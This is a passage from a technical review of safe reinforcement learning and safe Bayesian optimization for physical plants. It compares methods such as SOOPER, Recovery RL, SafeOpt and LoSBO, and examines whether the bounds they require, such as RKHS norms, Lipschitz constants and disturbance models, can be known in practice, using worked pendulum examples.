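The designer must also know the size of the disturbance to compute λ. A cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at a speed limit is not Lipschitz continuous, so the pendulum example violates the second assumption. Some of Wendl and colleagues' test tasks also violate it, because the cost jumps to 1 when a robot enters a hazard zone.

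### Results in simulation and on hardware

In the experiments, a group of neural networks replaces the Gaussian process, and their disagreement measures the uncertainty. Wendl and colleagues first trained fallback policies in simulators whose physics differed from the test plant's. The training model for a simulated car, for example, ignored the interaction between tires and ground. SOOPER satisfied the constraints throughout learning in all the tasks, with five runs per task. It also did so in a task where the agent saw only small grayscale images, and in another where the fallback policy came from 2 million recorded transitions.

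In the hardware test, a remote-controlled race car like the one in Vignola and colleagues' experiment had to reach a goal behind three tires. The fallback policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. Over five runs, SOOPER earned roughly twice the fallback policy's reward and met the safety constraint throughout. A second test used a fallback policy trained on 25,000 transitions from the real car, about ten minutes of driving. The car again improved while meeting the safety constraint.

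In a further test, Wendl and colleagues departed from the assumption about the disturbance by adding uniformly distributed noise of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1. They had trained the fallback policies without this noise. SOOPER still stayed within its limits in every task. They attribute this to the fallback policies being conservative enough to remain safe under the noise, which the proof would also require.

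### Starting from a set of safe policies

SOOPER builds on *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), which is designed for an agent that knows at least one safe policy. ActSafe also assumes Gaussian noise, Lipschitz continuity and a norm bound. The agent decides before each episode whether a whole policy is safe, and no fallback policy takes over during the episode.

In the theoretical version, a new policy counts as safe if it is close enough to a policy that the agent has already certified. The distance between the two limits how much their expected costs can differ. For each step, it includes the term

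T · C · L · |u − u′| / s

where T is the number of steps per episode, C is the highest cost of one step, L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, and u and u′ are the actions that the two policies would choose. On the pendulum, with T = 100, C = 1 and s = 0.1, L is at least 0.15, the effect of one newton-meter on the speed. If two policies always differ by 0.0001 newton-meters, this term adds up to 1.5 possible violations over a run. A safe set that grows by such small changes would hardly grow at all.

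The practical version therefore drops the distance and accepts any policy whose expected cost is within the budget on every plausible model. It spends its first episodes reducing the model's uncertainty and only then pursues the reward. The theorem covers only the final policy's quality, and the agent may perform arbitrarily badly before reaching that policy. Wendl and colleagues designed SOOPER's single objective to avoid this separate phase. They prove that SOOPER's total loss of reward during learning grows more slowly than the number of episodes, at least for very smooth kernels.

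With Gaussian processes, ActSafe explored a simulated pendulum and a cart with a pole for ten episodes each without incurring any safety cost. A version that planned with only the average model incurred costs. For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues used neural networks and gave the agent an initial 200,000 steps to collect data without penalty for unsafe behavior. They consider it impractical to ensure safety with a randomly initialized network and no other prior knowledge. These steps made up less than 5% of the data, and afterwards ActSafe violated its constraints far less than the methods they compared it with.

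### An emergency stop that always works

An agent that can always stop the plant doesn't need to predict where its actions lead. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) assumes an emergency-stop action that is certain to return the plant to its initial state from any other state. The agent needs only an estimate of each action's immediate safety cost, with an error bound that holds with high probability. It picks an action whose estimated cost plus error bound stays below the current threshold. If no action qualifies, it uses the emergency stop.

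The agent receives a penalty for each stop, and the penalty grows as the error bound shrinks. Early in training, the agent may stop only because its estimates are imprecise, but once they are precise, a stop probably means that the previous action was a mistake. The agent also revises the penalties in its stored experience as its estimates improve.

On two simulated navigation tasks, this method kept the total safety cost within its limit in every episode, while several standard methods exceeded it repeatedly, especially early in training. This method's final rewards were lower than those of the standard methods. Wachi and colleagues suspect that the stops kept the agent from exploring parts of the state space, because the error bounds were sometimes very conservative.

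A simulator can be reset from any state with a single command. On the physical pendulum, stopping the rod within one step when it is moving at the speed limit takes about twenty times the standard motor's torque, so the designer would have to add a powerful brake or someone would have to catch the rod. Wachi and colleagues defend the assumption for applications where human help is available, but concede that intervention can be too expensive in hazardous environments. Wendl and colleagues call the assumption restrictive because such an action can effectively stop time in any state.

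### A safe policy is a claim about the plant

Calling a fallback policy safe requires some knowledge of the plant, even though the designer doesn't have to write down any equations. A policy only turns states into actions, so whether it is safe depends on how the plant responds. Suppose the pendulum's fallback policy applies torque against the direction of motion. If the motor is connected backwards, the same policy speeds the rod up. A designer who calls this policy safe is therefore assuming that the motor is connected correctly and is strong enough to brake in time.

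This claim can contain much less information about the plant than a full model because it concerns only the states and actions that the fallback policy produces. For example, a policy that never applies more than 1 newton-meter of torque can be safe regardless of how the plant responds to 2 newton-meters.

SOOPER requires a stronger claim, that the fallback policy is safe on every plausible model and that the true plant is among those models. When the models come from a simulator, the designer has to bound the gap between simulation and reality. This bound is like the model error bound in Okawa and colleagues' method, except that it may vary with the state and action. In most of the simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the fallback policies on many versions of the simulator with different constants. For example, they varied the length of the cart's pole by up to 0.1 in either direction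 and also varied the strength of the cart's motor. Choosing such ranges requires the same kind of knowledge as Daş and colleagues' filter, which also starts from a range for each unknown constant.

Recorded data do not remove this requirement either, because collecting safe data already required a safe way to drive the car. The 25,000 transitions from the real race car came from a policy that the team had trained in a simulator.

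A designer could trust a fallback policy on its good record alone. If a policy has completed 300 independent runs without a violation, we can say with 95% confidence that it violates the constraint in at most about 1% of runs, as long as conditions stay the same. This conclusion requires no equations, but it covers only runs that the fallback policy controls from the start. SOOPER calls the policy in the middle of an episode, from states that the learning policy has reached. A braking policy that has always started with the rod hanging has no record at 5.5 radians per second near the top of a swing. To predict what happens there, the designer needs an assumption about the plant, which in SOOPER is the norm bound.

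A designer can also build a fallback policy from a few facts about the plant. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) combines two controllers. One uses linear feedback to hold a robot near a safe equilibrium, a state in which it can remain at rest. The other tries to bring the robot to one, and can be trained with reinforcement learning. For the pendulum, hanging straight down is an obvious equilibrium. But knowing that the rod can rest there, and how it responds to small torques, is already partial knowledge of its dynamics.

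The main advantage of a fallback policy is therefore that it requires knowledge in a form engineers can often supply. They already have simulators for many robots, and can train a cautious policy that controls a humanoid or acts on camera images much more easily than they can compute an invariant set. The policy can also guide learning. Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the target in a navigation task, so the agent had to explore more to find it. An agent that used a policy trained on the larger target as both its starting point and its fallback learned faster than one that started from the same policy but whose only fallback was emergency braking. Agents that started from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes.

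### Constrained policy optimization

Methods that learn from violations do without all of this. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced a widely used example. It sets a limit d on the expected discounted cost and improves the policy in small steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the rewards and costs.
2. Estimate from these records how changes to the policy would alter the expected reward and the expected cost.
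3. Choose the change that raises the estimated reward most, subject to an estimated cost of at most d and a limit δ on how much the new policy's action probabilities may differ from the old ones.

If no such change exists, the next update only tries to reduce the cost.

The estimates are accurate only for small changes, because a new policy leads the agent into different states. Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error. If the update satisfies the conditions in step 3 exactly, the expected cost of the new policy is at most

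d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average change in expected future cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose one action before returning to the old one.

This bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the permitted excess is 140. If the cost per step is at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case. Reducing the permitted excess to 1 would require a δ of about 0.0000005. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that provably never exceeds the cost limit, but note that its steps would be too small in practice.

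They tested the algorithm only in simulation, on a simple point robot, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. In one task, the robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. The algorithm kept the cost close to its limit in all the tasks. A fixed penalty for unsafe behavior was much harder to set. With a penalty weight of 1, the four-legged robot had enormous safety costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

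Every update is guaranteed to satisfy the constraint only if the starting policy already does. A designer who starts with a random neural network has no reason to believe that it does, and the agent can find out only by running the network on the plant. A designer who knows a safe starting policy has the same kind of knowledge that SOOPER requires. In Wachi and colleagues' navigation tasks, constrained policy optimization repeatedly violated the constraint early in training.

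### Recovery RL

An agent can also learn a fallback policy from violations. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train one policy to do the task and another, the recovery policy, to avoid violations. A neural network estimates the risk of each action, defined by

Q(x, u) = c + (1 − c) γ · (average Q at the next step)

where c is 1 if the state x violates a constraint and 0 otherwise. If the estimated risk of the action that the task policy proposes exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. Suppose γ is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.3. A certain violation six steps ahead has a risk of 0.26, and one five steps ahead has a risk of 0.33, so the recovery policy takes over five steps before the violation.

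The rule resembles SOOPER's, but its risk estimate is not proven to be an upper bound on the true risk. If the network underestimates the danger of an action it has never seen, nothing else stops the agent from taking it. The recovery policy is also learned and may fail. Thananjeyan and colleagues leave formal guarantees to future work, and note that their method would have guarantees similar to those of Fisac and colleagues if the dynamics and a robust invariant set were known.

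Both the risk network and the recovery policy learn from a set of recorded violations before the task begins. The team collected these deliberately, for example by starting the agent at various places in the navigation tasks and steering it toward the nearest obstacle. In a task where a robot arm had to pull one block out of a group without toppling any, they added noise to the arm's movements once it was close to the target block. Recovery RL performed much worse without this preparation. In the block task, it performed well with 1,000 recorded transitions but not with smaller datasets.

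In six simulated tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues measured a ratio of successes to violations 2 to 20 times as high as that of the next best method. They also tested a surgical robot that had to move its tip to within 2 millimeters of a target without touching plastic obstacles, using only camera images. There the ratio was three times as high, over three runs. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the network had detected the danger but the recovery policy could not avert it. The researchers suggest that the robot could call a human supervisor at that point instead.

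### Why the first trials remain unprotected

Neither method can guarantee safety in the first trials, for the reason the two pendulum plants illustrated. The risk network outputs a number even for a torque the agent has never tried, but that number depends on how the network extrapolates. In Recovery RL, the violations from which the agent learns about danger occur before training officially starts.

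A more recent method (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards*) lets the agent take actions that raise its predicted safety cost as long as the prediction is below a tolerance, and requires actions that lower it once the prediction is above. This resembles a control barrier function, but the predictions come from neural networks that learn by trial and error, so this method too cannot protect the plant until they are accurate. Chen and colleagues report nearly zero violations during training in simulation and 65% fewer violations than existing methods in two real manipulation tasks.

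### The case for cheap failures

One argument for learning from violations is that the alternatives are not always available. Chen and colleagues note that many safe methods require known dynamics or a default safe controller, which an engineer may not have. Thananjeyan and colleagues write that exact dynamics and constraints are often impossible to specify when the agent observes its environment through a camera.

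They also argue that a few supervised failures can prevent many uncontrolled ones. A person can steer a robot gently into an obstacle, whereas an untrained policy may hit it at full speed. On the pendulum, an engineer could set the speed limit at 6 radians per second even though the bearings can withstand 9. Violations up to 9 would then provide data without causing damage. The engineer would still have to know the speed at which damage begins and that the agent cannot exceed it while learning.

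Failures in simulation do even less harm, but the agent learns from them about the simulator. They make the first trial on the real plant safer only if the two are similar enough. Recent work therefore tries to account for the difference during training. SPiDR, the 2025 method that Wendl and colleagues used to train most of their fallback policies in simulation, varies the simulator's constants and penalizes actions whose results differ between the versions. The agent can fail in simulation as often as necessary, and it learns to avoid actions whose effects depend strongly on the unknown constants.

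Methods with safety theorems also use failures that do little harm. ActSafe's first 200,000 steps were unpenalized, and Vignola and colleagues started their simulated neural-network runs from data that a potentially unsafe policy had collected.

Wendl and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent starts with a cautious policy but learns without a safety guarantee. They gave the same starting policies to SOOPER and to two standard algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning, CRPO and a primal-dual method, which they describe as the usual choices for fine-tuning a policy from a simulator. Only SOOPER satisfied the safety constraint in every task. They then trained a policy with CRPO but used SOOPER's switching rule to supervise it on the test plant. This keeps SOOPER's safety guarantee, but the agent learned more slowly than with SOOPER alone and earned less reward. An agent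 can thus learn safely with an algorithm that has no guarantee of its own, provided that the designer can supply a fallback policy and a set of models that contains the real plant.

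## Whether the required bounds can be known in practice

Every safety guarantee so far depends on something the designer has to supply before learning starts, often a number such as a model error bound, a Lipschitz constant, or a limit B on the norm of an unknown function. Engineers can derive some of these numbers from physics. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can find the others without first running the plant in ways that might be unsafe.

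### Bounds that follow from physics

The pendulum's model error bound is a good case. In one step, gravity changes the rod's speed by

0.05 × 3g/(2l) × sin θ

where θ is the angle, l is the rod's length and g is 9.8. A sine never exceeds 1, which gives the earlier bound of 0.735 radians per second for a rod of one meter. The bound holds at every angle, including angles the rod has never reached, and the engineer needs no data from the plant to find it. The rod's mass cancels out, so only its length matters. If the rod could be a centimeter shorter than measured, the bound rises to 0.742.

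The slope of a sine never exceeds 1 either, so the same formula gives a Lipschitz constant of 0.735. Turning the rod by one radian changes the effect of gravity by at most that amount.

Under the squared-exponential kernel, this gravity term has an infinite norm on any range of angles, so no value of B is correct. This is true even though the term is a sine, and few functions are smoother. A function with a finite norm has only one analytic continuation beyond the range, and that continuation must fade to zero far away, whereas a sine keeps oscillating. A kernel that treats angles a full turn apart as identical gives the term a finite norm, about 1.14 with a length scale of 1. But the engineer can calculate this norm only with the formula that the agent was supposed to learn.

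### Why the norm is hard to bound

Fiedler and colleagues argue that this difficulty is general. They reviewed the known formulas for an RKHS norm, including one that builds it up from the function's values at more and more points and another that splits the function into frequencies and gives fast oscillations more weight. These formulas explain what the norm measures, but Fiedler and colleagues found no realistic case in which an engineer could use them to derive an upper bound from prior knowledge. This does no harm in many other uses of kernels, because the algorithm never needs the norm's value, but SafeOpt needs it to decide which settings are safe.

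The norm also depends heavily on the kernel. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) lists the norms of several simple functions under three Matérn kernels. On the interval from −1 to 1, sin(2πx) has a norm of 4.5 under the roughest kernel, 21.2 under the next and 64.7 under the smoothest. Its Lipschitz constant is about 6.3 and does not depend on the kernel.

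A designer cannot just choose a very large B to be safe. In the earlier dial example, the first run enlarged the safe set when B was 2. If B were 20, the lower edge of the band would be −0.73 after the same run, and SafeOpt could not certify any new position. It is also hard to say what counts as a large B for a function nobody has seen.

The assumption is still common. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) assumes a known norm, and *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) assumes a known bound on the norm. The proofs of Koller, Vignola, Wendl and their colleagues also require such a bound, so the criticism applies well beyond SafeOpt.

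### What happens with a fixed factor

Most programmers have avoided the problem by ignoring the formula for β, the number that multiplies the Gaussian process's uncertainty. Fiedler and colleagues list implementations that set β to 2, 3 or 4. The proof no longer applies with any such choice, so they tested whether it also causes violations in practice.

One experiment tested how often a Gaussian process's uncertainty band with β = 2 contains the whole function. It used 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and, for each function, 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements. A Gaussian process with the correct kernel was fitted to each set. On average, the band failed to contain the whole function for about 27% of the datasets. The standard deviation across functions was 39 percentage points, close to the largest possible for that average, which suggests that the band nearly always failed for some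 functions and hardly ever for others. The measurements covered only inputs from 0 to 1, while the check covered −2 to 2, so some failures may have occurred far from any data.

A failed band leads to an unsafe trial only if SafeOpt relies on it where it fails. The second test therefore ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 trials per run. With β = 2, an average of 3.95% of runs violated the safety limit, and on the worst function 2,862 of the 10,000 runs did. Other versions used the proper formula for β with different values of B. The table also includes LoSBO, the alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose. Performance is how far the algorithm had progressed by the end of a run, as a share of the distance from the safety limit to the function's maximum.

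| Version | Violations, average | Violations, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

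The proper formula permits violations in 1% of runs. With B = 2.5, the average violation rate is below this limit, but the guarantee is supposed to hold for every function, and the rate on the worst function is 13 times the limit. With twice the correct B, there are no violations, but two thirds of the runs never get started.

A wrong kernel has similar effects. SafeOpt also violated the limit when the kernel's length scale was four times too long, even though B was correct. (The printed rates are 12.57% for all runs and 9.43% for the worst function, which cannot both be right.)

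These are artificial functions, and Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have used SafeOpt successfully with fixed factors. They conclude that such versions are cautious rather than safe. An engineer could tune the factor until violations stop, but the method was meant to prevent the violations that occur during tuning.

### Safety from a Lipschitz constant and a noise bound

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, removes the Gaussian process from the safety decision. It keeps SafeOpt's rule for certifying a new setting x′ from a tried setting x, but replaces the lower edge of the band with y − E, where y is the measured value and E is the largest possible measurement error:

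y − E − L · |x − x′| ≥ h

The true value at x is at least y − E, so if E and L are correct, every trial is safe with certainty.

In the dial example, L was 2 and the first run gave a margin of 1.6. If the margin never differs from its average by more than 0.3 (three standard deviations), LoSBO certifies every position within (1.6 − 0.3)/2 = 0.65 of zero, compared with 0.53 for SafeOpt. A second run at 0.5 with a margin of 1.3 extends the safe range to 1.0, compared with 0.87 for SafeOpt.

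The Gaussian process still determines which certified setting to try next. A bad kernel or a small β can now make the search inefficient but not unsafe, so the engineer can adjust both during the run. LoSBO probably did better than SafeOpt in the table, even when SafeOpt had the correct B, because LoSBO could search with the optimistic β = 2 while SafeOpt had to use a much wider confidence band.

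Fiedler and colleagues do not prove that LoSBO explores well, and they suspect that it could get stuck on some unusual functions, although they never saw this happen. LoSBO also needs a hard limit on the noise, which rules out the normally distributed pushes of the running example. In the tests, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function on a fine grid and added 10%, so the results show that LoSBO works when L is right, but not that an engineer can find L.

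### Where a Lipschitz constant comes from

*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) gives physical knowledge and detailed simulations as sources for the Lipschitz bound L. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) used both in tuning the steering controller of a self-driving Opel Astra. The car had to stay within 2 meters of its planned path. As a test for dangerous oscillation, it also had to turn at no more than 0.2 radians per second after a simulated sideways disturbance.

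For their simulations, they estimated the Lipschitz constants from a grid of points and their knowledge of the car. For the real car, they relied on expert judgment and lessons from simulation. They scaled each controller parameter to between 0 and 1 and, when tuning one parameter, set the first constant to 4, which assumes that moving the parameter across its whole range changes the largest path error by at most 4 meters. An engineer who knows the car can judge whether that is true, but few could judge whether an RKHS norm is below 4.

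The car violated neither constraint in 15 trials with one parameter and 13 trials with three. The controller's score improved by 70% in the first series and by another 28%, from a new starting point, in the second. However, 28 trials without a violation are weak evidence that the constants were true upper limits. Menn and colleagues used a constant of 3 for the turning rate in simulation but only 1.5 on the car. Communication errors also gave the algorithm some false measurements, which a noise bound is supposed to exclude. In the simulations, an extension of SafeOpt with fixed settings had no violations either, so the study does not show that the Lipschitz rule was safer.

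*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review, warns that finding an upper bound on a Lipschitz constant is not trivial in practice. It is especially hard for a function that summarizes a whole run. For example, suppose a plant follows x(k+1) = ax(k), starts at 1 and runs for 100 steps. It ends at about 0.006 if the controller makes a equal to 0.95, and at about 131 if the controller makes a equal to 1.05. This change of 0.1 in a has little effect on a single step, but the effect compounds over the run. An engineer may therefore know a good Lipschitz constant for the plant's equations but have no useful one for how the outcome of a run depends on the controller's settings.

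### Estimating a bound from data that must already be safe

If neither physics nor simulation provides the number, the obvious alternative is to estimate it from measurements on the plant. The largest slope between any two measured points is an estimate of L. For the norm, the standard estimate from noise-free measurements y is

√(yᵀK⁻¹y)

where K is the matrix of kernel values between the measured inputs. This is the norm of the simplest function that passes through all the data.

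Both estimates can only be too low. A steeper section may lie between two measured points, and many more complicated functions pass through the same data. In the dial example, margins of 1.6 at position 0 and 1.3 at position 0.5 give a slope of 0.6 and a norm of 1.62, if we ignore noise. The data therefore rule out a B of 1 but are equally compatible with 2 and 20. *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021) suggests that experts multiply the estimate by a safety factor, but notes that this offers no hard guarantee.

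More measurements would raise the estimated Lipschitz constants toward their true values, but the agent may measure only where it already knows that the plant is safe, and it needs a bound on those constants to know this. Fiedler and colleagues therefore reject methods that estimate the constants from data in settings where every trial has to be safe.

The safe data may also be misleading. Suppose the motor excites a resonance just past position 1.0 on the dial, where the margin starts to fall by 5 for every unit. The measurements at 0 and 0.5 show a slope of only 0.6. An engineer who doubles this to L = 1.2 to be careful would certify every position up to about 1.3, even after allowing 0.3 for noise. If the margin at 1.0 is 1.0, it reaches zero at 1.2, so the certified positions beyond 1.2 are unsafe. The steepest part of a safety function often lies near the edge of the safe region, where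 a careful agent has the fewest measurements.

### Estimating the norm with random functions

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, answer that an estimate can still come with a guarantee if the designer accepts a different assumption. They agree that nobody knows how to guess the norm, but object that LoSBO's Lipschitz constant and noise bound are usually unknown as well. Their algorithm recalculates B after every trial:

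1. Generate 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far. Each is a sum of at least 500 kernel bumps. The data determine as many of the bumps' weights as there are measurements, and the others are random numbers between −1 and 1.
2. Calculate the norm of each function and sort the norms.
3. Discard the largest norms, about 78 of them with their settings, and use the largest that remains as B.

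A neural network makes a separate estimate, which can raise B but is not used in the proof. The rest of the algorithm works like SafeOpt.

The proof assumes that the true function's norm and the 1,000 random norms are independent draws from the same distribution. The true norm is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it rarely falls among the largest 78. With 99% confidence in the sample, B is large enough with probability at least 90%. The band's 1% failure rate lowers the guaranteed probability of a safe run to about 89%.

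A real plant has one fixed safety function, and nobody can sample from the distribution that produced it. Tokmak and colleagues concede that the random functions amount to a prior belief about the plant. An earlier version of the method, in *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), assumed instead that the average norm of the random functions is at least the true norm. They noted that this assumption can fail when the true norm is very large, the measurements are few and the range of the random weights is too small.

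The new assumption can fail in the same situation. A random function with 500 independent weights between −1 and 1 has a typical norm of √(500/3), or about 13, so early in the run B depends mainly on how many bumps the designer chose and how large their weights may be. If the true norm is 50, the first estimates will probably be far too low. The designer has replaced a guess about B with a guess about the random functions. Data can refine the new guess, but not in time to protect the first trials.

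Tokmak and colleagues tested the estimate on 200 artificial functions and found it too low for only two, which is well within the guarantee. But the test was easy because the artificial functions' true norms lay between 1 and 10, below the typical norm of the random functions.

Their other experiments are closer to practice. They trained policies for six simulated tasks, including a moon lander and an eight-motor walking robot, then changed the simulators, for example by adding wind. The algorithm learned a constant correction to each policy's actions, which improved the reward in all six tasks without a violation. SafeOpt often violated the limit when its assumed norm was small, and mostly explored too little or stopped early when the norm was large. Part of the new algorithm's advantage came from estimating a separate norm for the neighborhood of each trial. A function can be smooth near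 the safe settings and irregular elsewhere, so local norms permit larger steps. The algorithm also improved the controller of a real pendulum on a rotating arm in 30 trials, all of them safe.

In 2026, Tokmak and Fiedler joined Wenzel to develop a method with a firmer theoretical basis. It measures the function on increasingly fine grids and extrapolates the norm's final value from how quickly the estimates level off. The extrapolation relies on theorems that link this rate to the function's smoothness. On one-dimensional functions with known norms, the estimated upper bounds exceeded the true norms by at most about 0.5%, though one bound was too low by about 0.002%.

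This method needs noise-free measurements on a dense grid of up to 513 points in one dimension and 6,561 in two. Every point must also be safe to measure. Wenzel and colleagues applied it to a controller for a chemical reactor, where the unknown function was the control rule. A computer can evaluate such a rule anywhere without running the reactor, so the circularity does not arise. They leave to future work the noisy and restricted measurements that an agent gets from a real plant.

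### Why linear plants are easier

The circularity is much weaker when the designer knows that the plant is linear, because a measurement in one state then also constrains what happens in all the others. Suppose we know the effect of gravity and subtract it, and the pendulum's speed follows

next speed = a × speed + b × torque + push

where a and b are unknown and the push is at most 0.1 in either direction. The agent tries two things. From a speed of 2 with no torque, the next speed is 1.95, so a must lie between 0.925 and 1.025. From rest with a torque of 2, the next speed is 0.32, so b must lie between 0.11 and 0.21. If the model uses the middle of each range, its error is at most

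0.05 × |speed| + 0.05 × |torque|

At a speed of 6 with a torque of 2, the error bound is 0.4 radians per second. The agent has derived this bound for a speed three times as high as any it has visited. A Gaussian process with a length scale of 1 radian per second would provide almost no information about the plant at that speed.

Control engineers call this set-membership identification. Each new measurement can shrink the set of pairs (a, b) consistent with the data, but never enlarge it. If the pushes are spread evenly over their range, repeating the first trial 19 times reduces the width of the range for a from 0.1 to about 0.01 on average. If the pushes are normally distributed, they have no limit, and the agent can use a statistical interval instead. When such pushes have a known mean and a standard deviation of 0.1, 100 trials from rest at a torque of 2 determine b to within about 0.01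 with 95% confidence.

Identifying a plant with n state variables and m inputs takes at least n + m trials with linearly independent combinations of state and input. If the agent always applies torque in proportion to speed, for example, it can never separate the effect of speed from that of torque.

The first trial still has to be safe, so the designer needs some initial bound, but a very loose one is enough. Suppose the designer knows only that b lies between 0 and 10, when the true value is 0.15. Looking just one step ahead, a torque of 0.59 from rest is safe because it can raise the speed to at most 6 in the worst case. That trial narrows the range for b to a width of 0.34, so b can be no larger than 0.49. The next trial may then use a torque of at least 12, about twenty times as much. Dean and colleagues' method for linear plants also starts from rough knowledge of this kind.

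This can also work when the plant is nonlinear in its state. The pendulum's equation contains the sine of the angle, but its unknown constants only multiply functions that the engineer knows, so each measurement narrows the range of possible constants in the same way, as in the adaptive controllers of Srinivasan and colleagues.

The method relies on the equation having the right form, and data collected safely may not reveal that the form is wrong. Suppose the motor's braking effect weakens with the square of the speed, by 5% at a speed of 2 and by 45% at a speed of 6. With a torque of 2, the lost braking at the lower speed is only 0.015 radians per second, which is easy to miss among pushes of up to 0.1. An agent that has learned b from slow trials would expect almost twice as much braking at the speed limit as the motor can deliver.

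## Whether disturbances should be bounded or given a distribution

Control engineers disagree about whether to describe a disturbance with a hard bound or a probability distribution. Either description also has to cover disturbances the plant has not yet encountered, because trials that narrow down the strength of a motor can't reveal the next gust of wind.

A hard bound needs no probabilities, but the set W of permitted disturbances must include the worst one that will ever occur, and a robust controller always plans for that worst case. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Sub-Gaussian Noise* (Ao, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) reports that a robust controller could not find feasible plans for the paper's three simulated tasks.

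A distribution lets the controller ignore very rare pushes and count on some pushes canceling out. Suppose 25 independent pushes act on the pendulum's speed and nothing corrects for them. If each can differ from its average by up to 0.5 radians per second, the worst-case total deviation is 12.5. If each follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total exceeds its average by more than 1.12 only about 1.3% of the time. But the designer has to know how likely large pushes are, which is hard to estimate because any record contains few of them.

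A record of past pushes does not determine the hard bound either. The largest of 1,000 such normal pushes is typically about 0.32 above the average, and the largest of a million is about 0.49 above. If a designer uses the largest of 1,000 recorded pushes as the bound, later pushes will exceed it about ten times, on average, in a training run of 10,000 steps.

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) applies the hard-bound approach to systems whose physics is difficult to write down. It trains a controller against an opponent that disturbs a learned model's predictions, and it limits those disturbances to a set calibrated from data. This set has the same weakness, since a future disturbance may be larger than any in the data.

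### Kinds of disturbance and the proofs they break

| Disturbance | Definition | Proofs that break |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Every push lies in a known set W | Those that use the exact shape of a normal distribution |
| Normal (Gaussian) | The pushes follow a bell curve with known mean and covariance | Robust proofs, because no bounded W contains every push |
| Sub-Gaussian | The tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution | Those that use the exact normal quantile, and robust proofs if the pushes are unbounded |
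| State-dependent | The size or average of the pushes varies with the state | Those that use one fixed distribution |
| Correlated over time or with the input | Earlier pushes, or the agent's own torque, help predict the next push | Those that treat each push as an independent draw |

Sub-Gaussian disturbances are a compromise between the two positions. A push X with mean μ is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if, for every number s,

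E[exp(s(X − μ))] ≤ exp(σ²s²/2)

where E denotes the average. It follows that X exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most exp(−t²/(2σ²)). Normal disturbances satisfy this condition, as do all bounded ones. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses the same class for nonlinear plants.

Okawa and colleagues note that their method could handle other disturbances if the chance constraint can be suitably converted. For sub-Gaussian disturbances, the designer can replace the normal quantile with √(2 ln(1/r)), where r is the permitted chance of breaking one constraint. The table below applies this to the pendulum with r = 1.27%, no exploration noise and worst-case gravity.

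| What the designer knows about the push | Required margin | Exploration stops at a predicted speed of |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 0.1 | 2.24 × 0.1 = 0.22 | 5.04 |
| Sub-Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | √(2 ln(1/r)) × 0.1 = 0.30 | 4.97 |
| Never more than 0.5 from its average | 0.50 | 4.77 |
| Only its mean and standard deviation of 0.1 | 0.1/√r = 0.89 | 4.38 |

Giving up the exact bell curve therefore loses only 0.07 radians per second, but the designer still has to know σ. Ao and colleagues estimated it from 5,000 samples, and the estimate can be too low if the samples contain no very large pushes. The weaker assumption has a larger drawback in some other proofs. Vignola and colleagues say that their proof could use sub-Gaussian noise if the costs, rewards, dynamics and policies were Lipschitz continuous, but that the data required would then grow exponentially with episode length.

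A method that assumes one fixed noise distribution can fail badly when the noise depends on the state. In a simulated landing task, Ao and colleagues made the noise seven times stronger near the ground and computed regions that were supposed to contain the state 95% of the time. At the worst step, the regions based on a normal distribution contained it only 64% of the time. Regions based on sampled trajectories did no better, because the test used different inputs from the samples. The sub-Gaussian regions contained the state 98.6% of the time, because a single large enough σ covers the noise at every height.

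Correlation over time is harder to handle. Okawa and colleagues treat each push as an independent draw with the same average. Suppose instead that successive pushes have a correlation of 0.9, as they might in a slowly changing wind. After a push 0.2 above average, the next is expected to be 0.18 above average. At a predicted speed of 5.0, with worst-case gravity and as much exploration noise as the method permits, the chance of breaking the upper limit then rises from 1.3% to about 13%. The rod is also most likely to be near the limit after several strong pushes in the same direction, when another strong push is likely.

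Ao and colleagues' proof also fails here, because it requires each disturbance to have a mean of zero given all the earlier ones. A proof based on a hard bound still holds as long as every disturbance stays inside W. This is probably the best argument for hard bounds, since many real disturbances persist from one step to the next.

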